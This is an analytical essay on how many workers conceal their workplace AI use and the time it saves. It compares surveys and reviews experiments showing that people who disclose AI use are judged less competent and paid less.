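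Writer's and WalkMe's surveys can't separate these motives, because they record the reasons people give at one moment and don't test how behavior responds to a change in conditions. Reported sabotage barely changed between Writer's two surveys while the tools improved greatly, but the samples differ and most of the sabotage wasn't refusal. Sanders reports that frequent AI use and alarm about job losses both rose in Gallup's poll. Fear evidently doesn't stop most people from using AI, though it could still explain why some refuse.

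The most suggestive evidence about reassurance comes from the hospital and insurance company Kaiser Permanente. Its 2025 agreement with unions representing 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff gives workers a say in choosing, designing and introducing AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reports that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when reassurance came from union representatives they knew personally. This fits the idea that fear was holding them back. But the researchers were documenting a negotiation, not running an experiment, and workers may also have been more receptive because they trusted the representatives' opinion on whether the tools work.

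Agreements like the one at Eastern Illinois University offer a better chance to find out why staff refuse AI tools. If AI use rises there after the guarantee but stays flat at similar universities without one, staff probably refused partly because they feared losing their jobs. If use rises equally everywhere when a better model comes out, they probably refused because they thought the earlier tool wasn't good enough.

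## How many workers conceal their AI use

In the surveys with the most direct questions, about a third of workers who use AI say they keep it from their employer. Figures from other surveys range from under 10 percent to over 80 percent, mostly because those surveys measure different things. The surveys provide much less evidence on how much saved time workers hide.

Ivanti, an IT software company, found in 2025 that 32 percent of employees who use generative AI at work keep it secret from their employer. Fortune (2025) reported this as nearly a third of workers, but the figure covers only those who use AI. According to EMARKETER, 42 percent of employees in the six countries surveyed used generative AI at work, so about 13 percent of all employees were keeping their AI use secret.

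The consulting firm Deloitte found a similar rate in a much larger survey of 25,000 British workers in May and June 2026 (Telecompaper, *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*). Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports that 31 percent said they were using generative AI without their employer's knowledge. If the 31 percent refers only to AI users, who made up 63 percent of the sample, it equals about 20 percent of all British workers.

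### What the questions measure

Two of the best-known surveys measure discomfort with admitting AI use. Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2024) found that 52 percent of people who use AI at work are reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Slack's *The Fall 2024 Workforce Index Shows Executives and Employees Investing in AI* (2024) found that 48 percent of desk workers would be uncomfortable admitting to their manager that they had used AI for at least one of 11 common tasks. That figure includes workers who would be comfortable admitting to the other ten. Workers who are uncomfortable admitting their AI use may also still disclose it.

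The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The questions about work went only to employees, of whom Melbourne Business School counts more than 32,000. KPMG (2025) reports that 57 percent of these employees had used AI in "non-transparent ways".

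The 57 percent figure combines two behaviors, hiding the use of AI and presenting AI-generated content as one's own, so it is not simply the share of workers who hide AI from their boss. Fifty-five percent admitted to one behavior and 61 percent to the other. At least 61 percent must therefore have done one or both, so the 57 percent appears to be an average of the two rates. Both rates include people who had done it only "rarely". Without them, the rates fall to 39 and 42 percent.

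Other surveys ask whether workers have told anyone about their AI use, but many who haven't aren't trying to hide it. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports a survey by the software company Slingshot in which 45 percent of employees kept their AI use quiet. In the older generations, between 44 and 57 percent of workers said they don't disclose it because they don't feel the need to. Their managers still know no more about their AI use than if they had hidden it on purpose.

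The wording of a survey question can make the reported rate of concealment very high. HRreview's *Most workers ‘hide their AI use as training gap widens’* reports that 81 percent of British employees who use AI at least weekly did "not always" disclose it, a group that would include someone who discloses it nine times out of ten. The Guardian's *UK workers wary of AI despite Starmer’s push to increase uptake* (2025) describes a poll of British adults in which a third did not tell their bosses about their AI use, and only 13 percent discussed it openly with senior staff.

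Estimates of concealment can differ widely even between surveys with similar questions. In a survey by the payroll company Gusto, covered in EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily*, 45 percent of American employees had used AI at work without telling their supervisors. In a survey by the résumé company Resume Now, covered in Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026), 15 percent of American workers had used AI privately without telling their manager.

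Survey questions about banned tools measure shadow AI. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. At least twice as many of Deloitte's respondents had used AI without their employer's knowledge, so most of these workers were evidently not hiding a rule violation.

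The April 2026 survey that Deel cites covered 1,000 full-time American workers who were already worried about layoffs at their company. Of these, 607 had used AI to take on a coworker's tasks, and 62.8 percent of those 607, or about 38 percent of the whole sample, didn't tell their manager how much of the work AI was doing. At companies with many layoffs, 74.3 percent of respondents had used AI to take on a coworker's tasks. That figure doesn't measure concealment, so it isn't evidence that layoffs make workers more secretive.

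| Date | Who answered | Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 31,000 workers in 31 countries | Microsoft and LinkedIn | Being reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks | 52% of AI users |
| Fall 2024 | About 17,000 desk workers | Slack | Being uncomfortable telling a manager they used AI for any of 11 tasks | 48% of desk workers |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Over 32,000 employees in 47 countries | KPMG | How often they had avoided revealing AI use, or presented AI content as their own | 57% at least rarely |
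| 2025 | Employees in six countries | Ivanti | Keeping AI use secret from their employer | 32% of AI users |
| April 2026 | Over 1,000 American workers | Resume Now, via Trade and Industry Development | Having used AI privately without telling their manager | 15% of workers |
| April 2026 | 607 Americans who took on a coworker's tasks with AI | Survey cited by Deel | Not telling their manager how much of the work AI was doing | 62.8% |
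| May to June 2026 | 25,000 British workers | Deloitte, via Woollacott | Using AI without their employer's knowledge | 31% |
| May to June 2026 | The same workers | Deloitte, via Claims Journal | Having used a tool their employer bans or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Published June 2026 | Office workers | Udinmwen | Secretly using banned tools | About 66% |

### Why the percentages don't form a trend

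The 57 percent figure from early 2025 includes passing off AI text as one's own, and the later figures of about a third don't, so the table doesn't establish that concealment rose and then fell. The two results on banned tools appeared within a few months of each other but differ by more than 50 percentage points, far more than workers' behavior could plausibly have changed in that time.

As more workers use AI, concealment can become less common among AI users but more common among workers overall. In the euro area, the share of workers who use AI doubled from 26 to 52 percent between 2024 and 2026. If the share of users who hide it fell from 40 to 30 percent over the same period, the share of all workers who hide it would have risen from about 10 to 16 percent.

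Repeating the same survey gives a better comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that in WalkMe's surveys, the share of American workers who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7 percent in 2025 to 32.5 percent in 2026. Workers may have become more open about using AI. They may also have stopped thinking of this as passing off work, now that so many of their colleagues write with AI.

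Deloitte (2025) also repeated a survey of workers whose employers provide generative AI. The share who broke company policy by using unapproved tools fell from 43 to 37 percent in one quarter. These figures measure shadow AI, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend. Deloitte plans to repeat its British survey every six months, which should make trends easier to identify if it keeps the questions the same.

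### The reasons workers give

The ratchet effect predicts that workers hide AI because they fear more work or the loss of their job. Some do, but other reasons are at least as common. Ivanti's results can be converted into shares of all employees:

| Reason for keeping AI use secret | Share of those who keep it secret | Approximate share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the "secret advantage" | 36% | 5% |
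| Fear that their job may be cut | 30% | 4% |
| Not wanting people to question their ability | 27% | 4% |
| Negative public perception of AI | 24% | 3% |

The percentages in the middle column add up to more than 100, so people could give more than one reason. Only about one employee in 25 was hiding AI use out of fear for their job. EMARKETER says employees also worried about a heavier workload, which is closer to the ratchet effect than job loss is.

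More workers say they worry about being replaced, but the surveys asked both people who hide their AI use and people who don't. In the Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, 53 percent of AI users feared that using it would make them look replaceable, according to The Decoder. Claims Journal reports that 63 percent of Deloitte's British respondents worried that their manager might think AI can do their job. That is at least twice the share who used AI without their employer's knowledge, so many of the worried respondents must either use AI openly or not use it.

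Slingshot's survey also suggests that only a minority of workers are motivated by job fears. BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears* reports that 24 percent of employees cited job security, about half as many as employers had assumed. The survey had only 500 respondents. Workers may also find it easier to tell a pollster they fear being judged than to admit they are protecting an easy job.

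Many workers, especially younger ones, worry about how others will see their AI use. BetaNews reports that 47 percent of the Generation Z workers in Slingshot's survey were concerned about being judged and 44 percent about seeming to cut corners. Salesforce, which owns Slack, reports that the top reason for discomfort in Slack's survey was that using AI feels like cheating, followed by the fear of seeming less competent. HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* reports that about a quarter of the British workers in the Guardian's poll thought coworkers would question their ability if they admitted using AI.

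Embarrassment about AI use can depend on the audience. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes people who would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they had used AI. One respondent was proud of some AI-assisted work but would still be careful about disclosing the AI use because "there is a stigma". A lecturer would not tell colleagues who were enthusiastic about AI that an experiment with it had failed. Colleagues who don't hear about such failures may overestimate how well AI works.

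Workers who break their employer's rules by using AI have another reason to keep quiet about it. Claims Journal reports that the police force in Gloucestershire, England, dismissed a member of staff who had used AI against its rules and got around blocked websites with personal accounts. But in KPMG's survey, 56 percent of workers had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Some workers also use unapproved tools for reasons unrelated to secrecy. When Microsoft asked British workers why they used such tools, 41 percent said they were used to them in their personal lives and 28 percent said their company didn't provide an approved option.

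These motives lead workers to hide different things. If the office worker with the weekly sales report is embarrassed about using a chatbot, they can hand the report in after two hours and let everyone assume they write fast. The employer then sees the time saved but doesn't know about the AI. A worker who fears being given a second report may use the chatbot openly but hide the three hours it saves. A worker who wants to beat colleagues to a promotion has to let the boss see better or faster work, so they hide the method instead. *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report on this last kind of secrecy, in which workers keep their prompting methods private. Of the three workers, only the one who fears more work withholds the whole gain from the firm.

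### Whether workers also hide AI use from researchers

Surveys of concealment miss anyone who hides AI use from researchers as well as from their boss. KPMG's survey was anonymous, but its report warns that social desirability bias may have led people to underreport inappropriate AI use.

Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) concluded in *Underreporting of AI Use* that social desirability bias makes people underreport their AI use. They used indirect questioning, asking 338 university students about their peers' AI use as well as their own. A student who is embarrassed to admit using ChatGPT has less reason to hide its use by unnamed classmates. The students reported more AI use among their peers than they reported for themselves.

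The gap could also appear if every student answered honestly but overestimated how much other students use AI. Suppose that a share u of students really use AI, a share h of those users deny it, and students overestimate their peers' use by e. Then

share who admit using AI = u × (1 − h)

estimated share of peers who use AI = u + e

gap = u × h + e.

For example, suppose that 60 percent of students say they use AI, but on average they think 80 percent of their peers do. If they are right about their peers, a quarter of users are denying it. If they are all honest about themselves, they overestimate their peers' use by 20 points. Both explanations fit these answers. Overestimation is plausible because a classmate who uses ChatGPT for everything is more memorable than several who don't use it. Researchers could check for it by also asking about a habit that nobody is embarrassed by, such as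 using a calendar app. If students overestimate how many of their peers do that, they may well overestimate AI use too.

Results for students may not apply to employees, because a student who admits using AI may be confessing to cheating, while an employee may be required to use it. Imas has remarked that employees may instead overreport their use. This seems likely at companies with usage mandates, at least when the employer is asking.

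KPMG's survey allows a rough comparison among employees. Forty-seven percent said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63 percent had seen or heard of other people doing so. This might look like evidence that some people were lying about themselves, but several colleagues can notice the same person. If 47 percent of workers misuse AI and each worker knows the habits of two randomly chosen colleagues, the chance of knowing at least one who misuses it is

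1 − 0.53² = 72 percent.

A gap of 16 points is therefore no sign of dishonesty.

A list experiment doesn't rely on workers' guesses about their peers. Researchers randomly split workers into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I drink coffee at work". The other sees the same four plus "I have hidden my use of AI from my manager". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.3, about 40 percent of workers have hidden their AI use. Because people give only a number, hardly any of them have to reveal that they have hidden it. Researchers can then ask a third group directly. If only 30 percent say yes, about a quarter of those who hide their AI use from managers are also hiding it from researchers.

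But the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If answers typically vary by about one statement from person to person, a survey of 1,000 workers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, too wide to detect that difference. With 25,000 workers, as in Deloitte's survey, the margin would be about 2.5 points.

Another approach is to compare workers' answers with usage logs. Cyberhaven, a data security company, tracks how data moves across hundreds of companies, and Claims Journal reports that a third of employees accessed AI through personal accounts. In Deloitte's survey, 46 percent of respondents said they were using free AI tools at work. If that figure covers only AI users, it amounts to about 29 percent of all workers. The tracked rate isn't much higher than the rate workers report, so this comparison shows no sign that they are hiding personal accounts from researchers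 on a large scale. However, the two sources cover different people, and Cyberhaven's customers are companies worried enough about leaks to pay for tracking. The tracking may also miss AI use on workers' own phones.

The best test would compare employees' answers with their own logs. Employers could do this, but workers may be less candid when the employer is asking. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of 11 software teams, for example, the teams' organization commissioned the study, a member of its staff did the interviews, and nobody checked the answers against behavior. The question about AI policy offered the answer "Yes, and follows it" but had no option for someone who knew the policy and broke it. The study acknowledges these limits and says the data can't show how much the setting influenced the answers.

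### How little the surveys say about hidden time

We know much less about how much saved time workers hide from their managers than about how many workers hide their AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau and the Real-Time Population Survey measure how many hours workers think AI saves them, while surveys like Ivanti's measure how many workers keep their AI use secret. To estimate hidden time, researchers would need to ask the same workers how many hours AI saves them and how many of those hours their managers know about.

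The closest figure comes from a résumé company's February survey of 1,000 full-time American workers. *47% of Workers Use AI to Finish Work Early* (Kurtuy, 2026) reports that 47 percent used AI to finish faster and spent the extra time on personal activities while being paid. Kurtuy writes that their employers have no idea. The figure is a share of workers, not hours, so someone who once left ten minutes early could count as much as someone who takes every afternoon off.

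Deloitte similarly reported in 2026 that 44 percent of British workers had used AI to automate part of their job, "often without their employer's knowledge". "Often" could mean a third of these workers or nearly all of them, and the automated part could be as small as one email a week.

How much saved time goes unreported depends on how much time workers who hide their AI use save compared with other users, which is unknown. Bick and colleagues' estimate of the time AI saves works out to 53 minutes a week, averaged across all workers. Suppose that 32 percent of users hide their AI use, as in Ivanti's survey, and that hiding the use also hides all the time it saves. The hidden time then averages roughly 17 minutes a week across all workers if those who hide their use save as much time as other users, 26 minutes if they save twice as much, and 10 minutes if they save half as much.

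Even this range is too narrow, because hiding AI use and hiding time are separate choices. A worker who secretly uses a chatbot to produce more reports hides no time. The office worker whose manager knows about the chatbot but still expects the sales report to take five hours hides time, but would truthfully tell Ivanti that their AI use is no secret. The hidden time could be close to zero if most workers are like the first, or close to the full 53 minutes if most are like the second.

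## Whether workers are penalized for being open about AI

Many workers who keep quiet about AI say they fear looking lazy or incompetent. Experiments suggest that this fear is often justified. People who learn that a worker used AI tend to think less of the worker, trust them less and pay them less, even when the work is identical. This penalty shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when the people judging the work use AI themselves. In most of the experiments, participants learn only that a worker used AI, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens to workers who reveal how much time it saves.

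### Judgments of competence and honesty

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which tested whether people expect to be judged harshly for using AI and whether they actually are. In one, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to mention the tool.

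Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either of the other groups. The 384 descriptions varied in the employees' age, gender and occupation, but none of these affected the penalty.

The raters knew almost nothing about the employees beyond one sentence about a chatbot. A manager who has read someone's sales reports for five years has much better evidence of their ability. Reif told Dolan that the penalty may be weaker between people who already work together.

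Disclosing AI use can also make people doubt a worker's honesty. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied trust in supervisors, subordinates, professors and others who said they had used AI. Their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people consistently showed that those who admitted using AI were trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. But *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, also from the university, reports that workers lose even more trust if someone else reveals their AI use than if they disclose it themselves.

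Whether it pays to stay silent therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If admitting AI use costs a worker D in lost trust and exposure costs E, a worker who cares only about trust does better by hiding it when the chance of exposure is below

D / E.

If being caught using AI does twice as much damage as admitting it, for example, a worker is better off hiding it unless the chance of being caught is above 50 percent. The chance is probably much lower for someone who drafts a report with a chatbot on their own phone.

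### Lower pay for the same work

People also pay AI users less. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants, most of whom decided how much to pay a worker. Some learned that the worker used AI, while others usually heard nothing about AI.

| What people decided | Worker used AI | No mention of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new freelance designer for an ad | $33 | $47 |
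| Payment to a designer they had worked with for four years | $40 | $53 |
| Bonus for a freelance designer | $15 | $27 |
| Bonus for a salaried designer | $16 | $31 |
| Real bonus for a gig worker, up to $5 | $2.28 | $3.27 |

In the last row, gig workers wrote social media posts promoting a fictional coffee maker, and the researchers picked four of similar length and quality. Each of 505 "managers" read one post and set a bonus for its writer, knowing the researchers would use these decisions to pay the writer real money. The researchers randomly chose which managers were told that the writer had used AI, whether or not it was true, so the quality of the posts can't explain the difference.

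In the first and last rows, AI users got about 30 percent less. But the managers weren't spending their own money and would never need the worker again. A business that cuts a good designer's pay by 30 percent for using AI may lose the designer to a competitor.

People don't seem to penalize workers simply for needing help. Participants offered $54 when a designer worked with another designer, $49 when the designer worked alone, and $35 when the designer used AI. They may have offered the pair more partly because they expected two people to share the money.

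Kim and colleagues attribute the pay cut to people's belief that AI users deserved less credit. In one study, that belief statistically accounted for over half of the cut, but participants answered the questions about credit after setting the pay, so they may have been justifying the cut. Some AI users agree that they deserve less credit. One person quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* would disclose AI-generated work because otherwise "I'd be taking way more credit than I deserve".

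Contracts offered some protection. In one scenario, a web designer did an extra task for which the company normally paid a $100 bonus. The loss of credit reduced the bonus by about $27 when paying it was only customary, and by about $17 when the designer's contract guaranteed it. The difference is only just statistically significant. Freelancers often have no such guarantee, and *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) adds that their reputations depend on clients' evaluations, so freelancers who admit using AI could lose future jobs as well as part of their current fee.

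In another scenario, which came closer to revealing a productivity gain, participants imagined running a business whose five employees had become slightly more productive over the year. Seventy-nine percent would raise the employees' pay if given no explanation for the gain, but only 52 percent would if it came mainly from new AI tools the employer had provided. Participants may reasonably have given the employer some of the credit. Even so, a worker who produces more and wants a raise has a reason not to mention AI.

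Some people will spend their own money to punish AI users. In an experiment reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), online workers earned a £1 bonus by counting emoji in five pictures, and some of them could look up an AI's answers. The researchers then gave 491 other people 40 pence each, which they could keep or use to destroy the workers' bonuses. They destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of a worker who had used AI for all five pictures, compared with about 10 percent for a worker who had no access to AI.

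This punishment was cheap, since each penny spent on it took five pence from the worker's bonus, and a worker who let AI count all the emoji had contributed almost nothing. The result is more informative about honesty. Workers who reported using AI for every picture lost an average of 32 percent of their bonus, while those who reported using none lost about 12 percent. People were slightly suspicious of reports of no use, but a heavy user who lied would still have saved about a fifth of the bonus.

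### When workers can't hide their AI use

A penalty for disclosing AI use doesn't necessarily reduce output. If the worker with the weekly sales report uses a chatbot secretly, the report still takes two hours instead of five, and the employer loses only information. But output can fall if workers avoid useful AI for fear of being judged.

David Almog, a researcher at Northwestern University, tested for this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by making AI use impossible to hide. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 Americans through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. For each of 50 images, the worker chose a category and then saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 85 percent of the time. If the two differed, the worker could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's.

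Everyone received $10. Almog also promised to rehire 30 percent of the workers at double the pay, guided by scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. He randomly divided the workers into three groups. For one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the other two, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist was supposed to predict their accuracy at the same task with the same AI, so they had no official reason to avoid using it.

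| | AI use hidden from HR | AI use visible to HR |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answer correct | 55% | 56% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose AI use was visible switched about two fewer times over the 50 images and got one or two fewer images right. This was lost output, not just underreporting, because the software recorded every switch and Almog checked the final answers against the correct categories. Workers could appear less reliant on AI only by using it less.

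Workers with visible AI use did not make up the loss by trying harder or by rejecting only bad recommendations. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but these answers were not significantly more accurate. They were also no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Almog simulated what would have happened if workers with hidden AI use had randomly given up 14 percent of their switches. In the simulation, their average gain in accuracy from AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points that workers with visible AI use gained.

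Almog uses a simple model to explain the loss. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer, p, is below the AI's chance of being right, k. Now suppose that the evaluator penalizes each percentage point of AI use as much as a loss of m percentage points of accuracy. To get the best score, the worker should then switch only if

p < k − m.

To see whether workers would impose such a penalty themselves, Almog asked 93 of the rehired workers to score 20 profiles of other workers. The raters earned more if the worker they were later matched with did well, and a higher score made a match with that worker more likely. They still took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use, while adding one point for each percentage point of accuracy. Three extra switches to the AI's answer therefore hurt a worker's score slightly more than one wrong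 answer. With this penalty and an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, a worker who wants a high score should keep any answer they are more than 49 percent sure of, even when the AI is much more likely to be right.

Almog told one of the two groups whose AI use was visible that the HR specialist already knew about all the candidates' strong track records. These workers used AI just as little as the other group with visible use. Some said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and they used less AI to try to meet them.

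The workers seem to have worried most about looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they chose a compliment to appear in the public feedback on their Upwork profile. The share who chose praise for confidence in their own judgment rose from 12 to 26 percent when the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more than average.

The experiment's result may not fully apply to chatbots. Each switch revealed that the worker had abandoned a first answer, so the HR specialist could estimate how well the worker would have done alone. Someone who drafts a report with a chatbot from the start leaves no such record. But the result suggests that employers who log AI use may discourage it unless staff believe the logs won't count against them.

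### What workers hide and what they protect

Workers are more willing to hide some things than others. Van Nuenen and colleagues analyzed 1,250 interviews for five things that AI can obscure: a worker's effort, attention, gaps in knowledge, personal voice, and ability to stand behind the work. They counted how often people described letting AI obscure each one and how often people resisted.

They found 822 cases of people letting AI obscure their effort, attention or gaps in knowledge, and only 50 of people resisting. There were 464 cases of people letting AI obscure their voice or their ability to stand behind the work, and 344 of people resisting. Workers were especially ready to hide what they didn't know, resisting in fewer than 2 percent of the cases involving gaps in knowledge. For example, a medical student asked an AI tool the questions they were "too nervous to ask in real life",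 so the senior doctors never learned what the student needed help with.

Scientists were the most concerned with being able to stand behind their work. One checked every reference because "about half the time the AI will give quotes that don't exist", and expert reviewers would notice. Workers are thus careful about what others can check, but readily hide how little effort they made, which a finished report doesn't reveal.

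Making AI write in one's own voice can also hide its use. A nursery teacher trained an AI tool on examples of their own writing so that its reports on the children would sound like them. They didn't tell colleagues, because "there's a bit of stigma around it". Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 office workers and other professionals for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* and found that they saw removing the signs of AI as proof of expertise. This hid how they used AI as well as the fact that they used it, so their colleagues had fewer chances to learn from them.

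In one interview that Van Nuenen's group analyzed, the owner of a small handyman business described realizing that their graphic designer was "just using AI" and then writing instructions for her as if prompting the AI directly. The owner said they "really ought to just skip the middleman". The designer apparently heard nothing about this. If other employers react as quietly, workers who have lost work because of AI may not know why, and surveys of workers will miss part of the penalty.

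A language model did most of the sorting in this analysis, and it agreed poorly with human readers about whether workers could stand behind their work. But the readers found the same overall contrast when they sorted a sample of 50 interviews themselves.

### Whether the penalty fades as AI spreads

People who use AI generally judge other users less harshly. In one of Reif and colleagues' experiments, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and earned more if the candidate they chose performed well. Dolan reports that managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it every day. The task also mattered, as candidates who used AI seemed slightly more suitable than those who didn't for sending personalized emails, which AI does well. Niszczota and Grützner likewise found that regular AI users increased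 their punishment less than other participants did as the people they were judging used more AI.

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed software engineers identical code and varied only whether its author had supposedly used AI. The engineers rated the author's competence 9 percent lower when they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* quotes the researchers' conclusion that using technology "signals a lack of competence to perform the task independently".

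The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. They rated AI users 0.46 standard deviations lower, a moderate difference, while reviewers who had adopted it rated them only 0.02 lower. If u is the share of reviewers who use AI, the average penalty is about

0.46 × (1 − u) + 0.02 × u.

At this company, 41 percent of reviewers used AI, so the expected penalty is 0.28, close to the measured 0.31. If 90 percent used it, the expected penalty would be 0.06. This estimate assumes that new users will judge others as early users do. But engineers who adopted AI early probably liked it already, and someone who starts because their boss insists may still look down on people who use it.

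A newer experiment at Microsoft suggests that the penalty can disappear once nearly everyone uses AI. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 of the company's engineers to review four pieces of code each. Almost 98 percent of them used AI to write code at least occasionally. Each piece of code came with a randomly assigned note stating whether its author had used AI.

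The note made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author. The margin of error was small enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found. The same engineers rated identical code lower when its author had a junior job title, so irrelevant information could affect their ratings.

However, some reviewers may have missed the note about AI, which was one sentence in the description of the code, while the author's job title appeared at the top of the screen. At least some noticed it, since reviewers mentioned AI in 12 percent of their written comments on code labeled as AI-assisted and in 3 percent of their comments on other code. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may be unusually comfortable with them.

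Widespread AI use doesn't seem to be enough by itself to remove the penalty for disclosing it. In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian asked 961 American office workers and other professionals to judge a colleague by an email summarizing a business proposal. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI, although the email was the same. In a separate Atlassian survey a few weeks later, 94 percent of such workers said they used AI themselves, and nearly 80 percent said they were open about it with managers and peers.

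Younger people can penalize disclosed AI use more than older people do. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people viewed advertisements for fictional family doctors. Doctors who said they used AI seemed less warm and less competent, especially to younger participants. Patients may judge doctors differently from how workers judge colleagues, but professionals who serve the public may still face a penalty even after their coworkers accept AI.

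### Where the employer rewards AI use

An employer's attitude toward AI may matter more than how many people use it. Atlassian asked participants how their teams regarded AI. Among those whose workplaces celebrated it, the tendency to see AI users as lazy almost disappeared, and participants saw AI users as more efficient than colleagues who didn't mention AI. But Atlassian did not assign people to these workplaces, so those who worked there may already have been keener on AI. Atlassian also sells workplace software and benefits if employers promote such tools.

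If an employer rewards AI use, workers have a reason to disclose it and even to exaggerate it, and they may use AI when they shouldn't. In Almog's model, such a reward makes m negative. If each percentage point of AI use is worth the same as 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and the AI is right 85 percent of the time, workers should follow it unless they are at least 95 percent sure of their own answer. Someone who is 90 percent sure would then switch to the AI's answer, which is more likely to be wrong. Rewarding AI use for its own sake therefore lowers accuracy, as penalizing it does.

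Even where workers can safely admit to using AI, it may not be safe to admit how much time it saves. Atlassian also varied the reason the colleague gave for using AI. When the colleague said it "saved me time", 43 percent of participants would recommend them for the project, compared with 51 percent when the colleague said it supported the team and the client. Even an employer that celebrates AI may assign more work to people who say it saves them time.

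## Whether workers reveal gains when they share in them

If workers hide gains because they would lose money or free time by revealing them, paying them enough should persuade them to reveal the gains. A field experiment in Pakistan found that a fairly small payment can do this, although the payment came from the researchers rather than the employers. There is less evidence about AI, and most of it concerns how workers react to a threat rather than a reward.

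### Soccer balls in Pakistan

Factories in the Pakistani city of Sialkot make about 30 million soccer balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers called cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, leave gaps when packed together, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent of each sheet they cut into pentagons. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a die they designed to pack the pentagons more tightly. It raised the yield from about 250 to at least 270 pentagons a sheet and cut total costs by about 1 percent, in an industry with average profit margins of 8 percent.

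In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. Fifteen months later, only five of them had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. Eighteen of the firms that weren't using it ranked their reasons, and ten put their cutters' unwillingness first.

The cutters had good reason to be unwilling, because more than 90 percent of firms paid them by the piece and the new die slowed them down. In later tests, cutting a sheet took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds with the new die and about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. The owner would save on leather, but the cutter would earn less per hour. One cutter privately told the researchers that the die gave him 10 to 12 extra pentagons a sheet, then told the owner it gave "only 2 to 4". The most enthusiastic user was a large firm that had not received a free die and bought 40. Unusually, it paid its cutters a monthly salary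 plus a bonus.

Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners believed cutters who had an obvious reason to mislead them. In the model, a new die might be useless, might be faster, or might save material but slow the cutter down. Owners and cutters both want a faster die and neither wants a useless one, so the owner usually does well to follow the cutter's advice, which is bad only in the third case. A manager who asks staff about a new chatbot is in a similar position. Staff will complain honestly if it is useless, so their opinion is worth having, but they may understate how much time a good one saves.

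In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. At 15 firms, they explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings, $150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer, for showing the owner that they could use the die. The cutter had to cut 272 pentagons from a sheet in three minutes. The other 16 firms got a reminder about the die and the offer of another demonstration.

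Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those in the bonus group had adopted it and none in the other group had. The sample is small, but the difference is statistically significant in a test designed for small samples. The median firm could save $413 a month with the die, so it would have earned back the $270 in bonuses in about three weeks.

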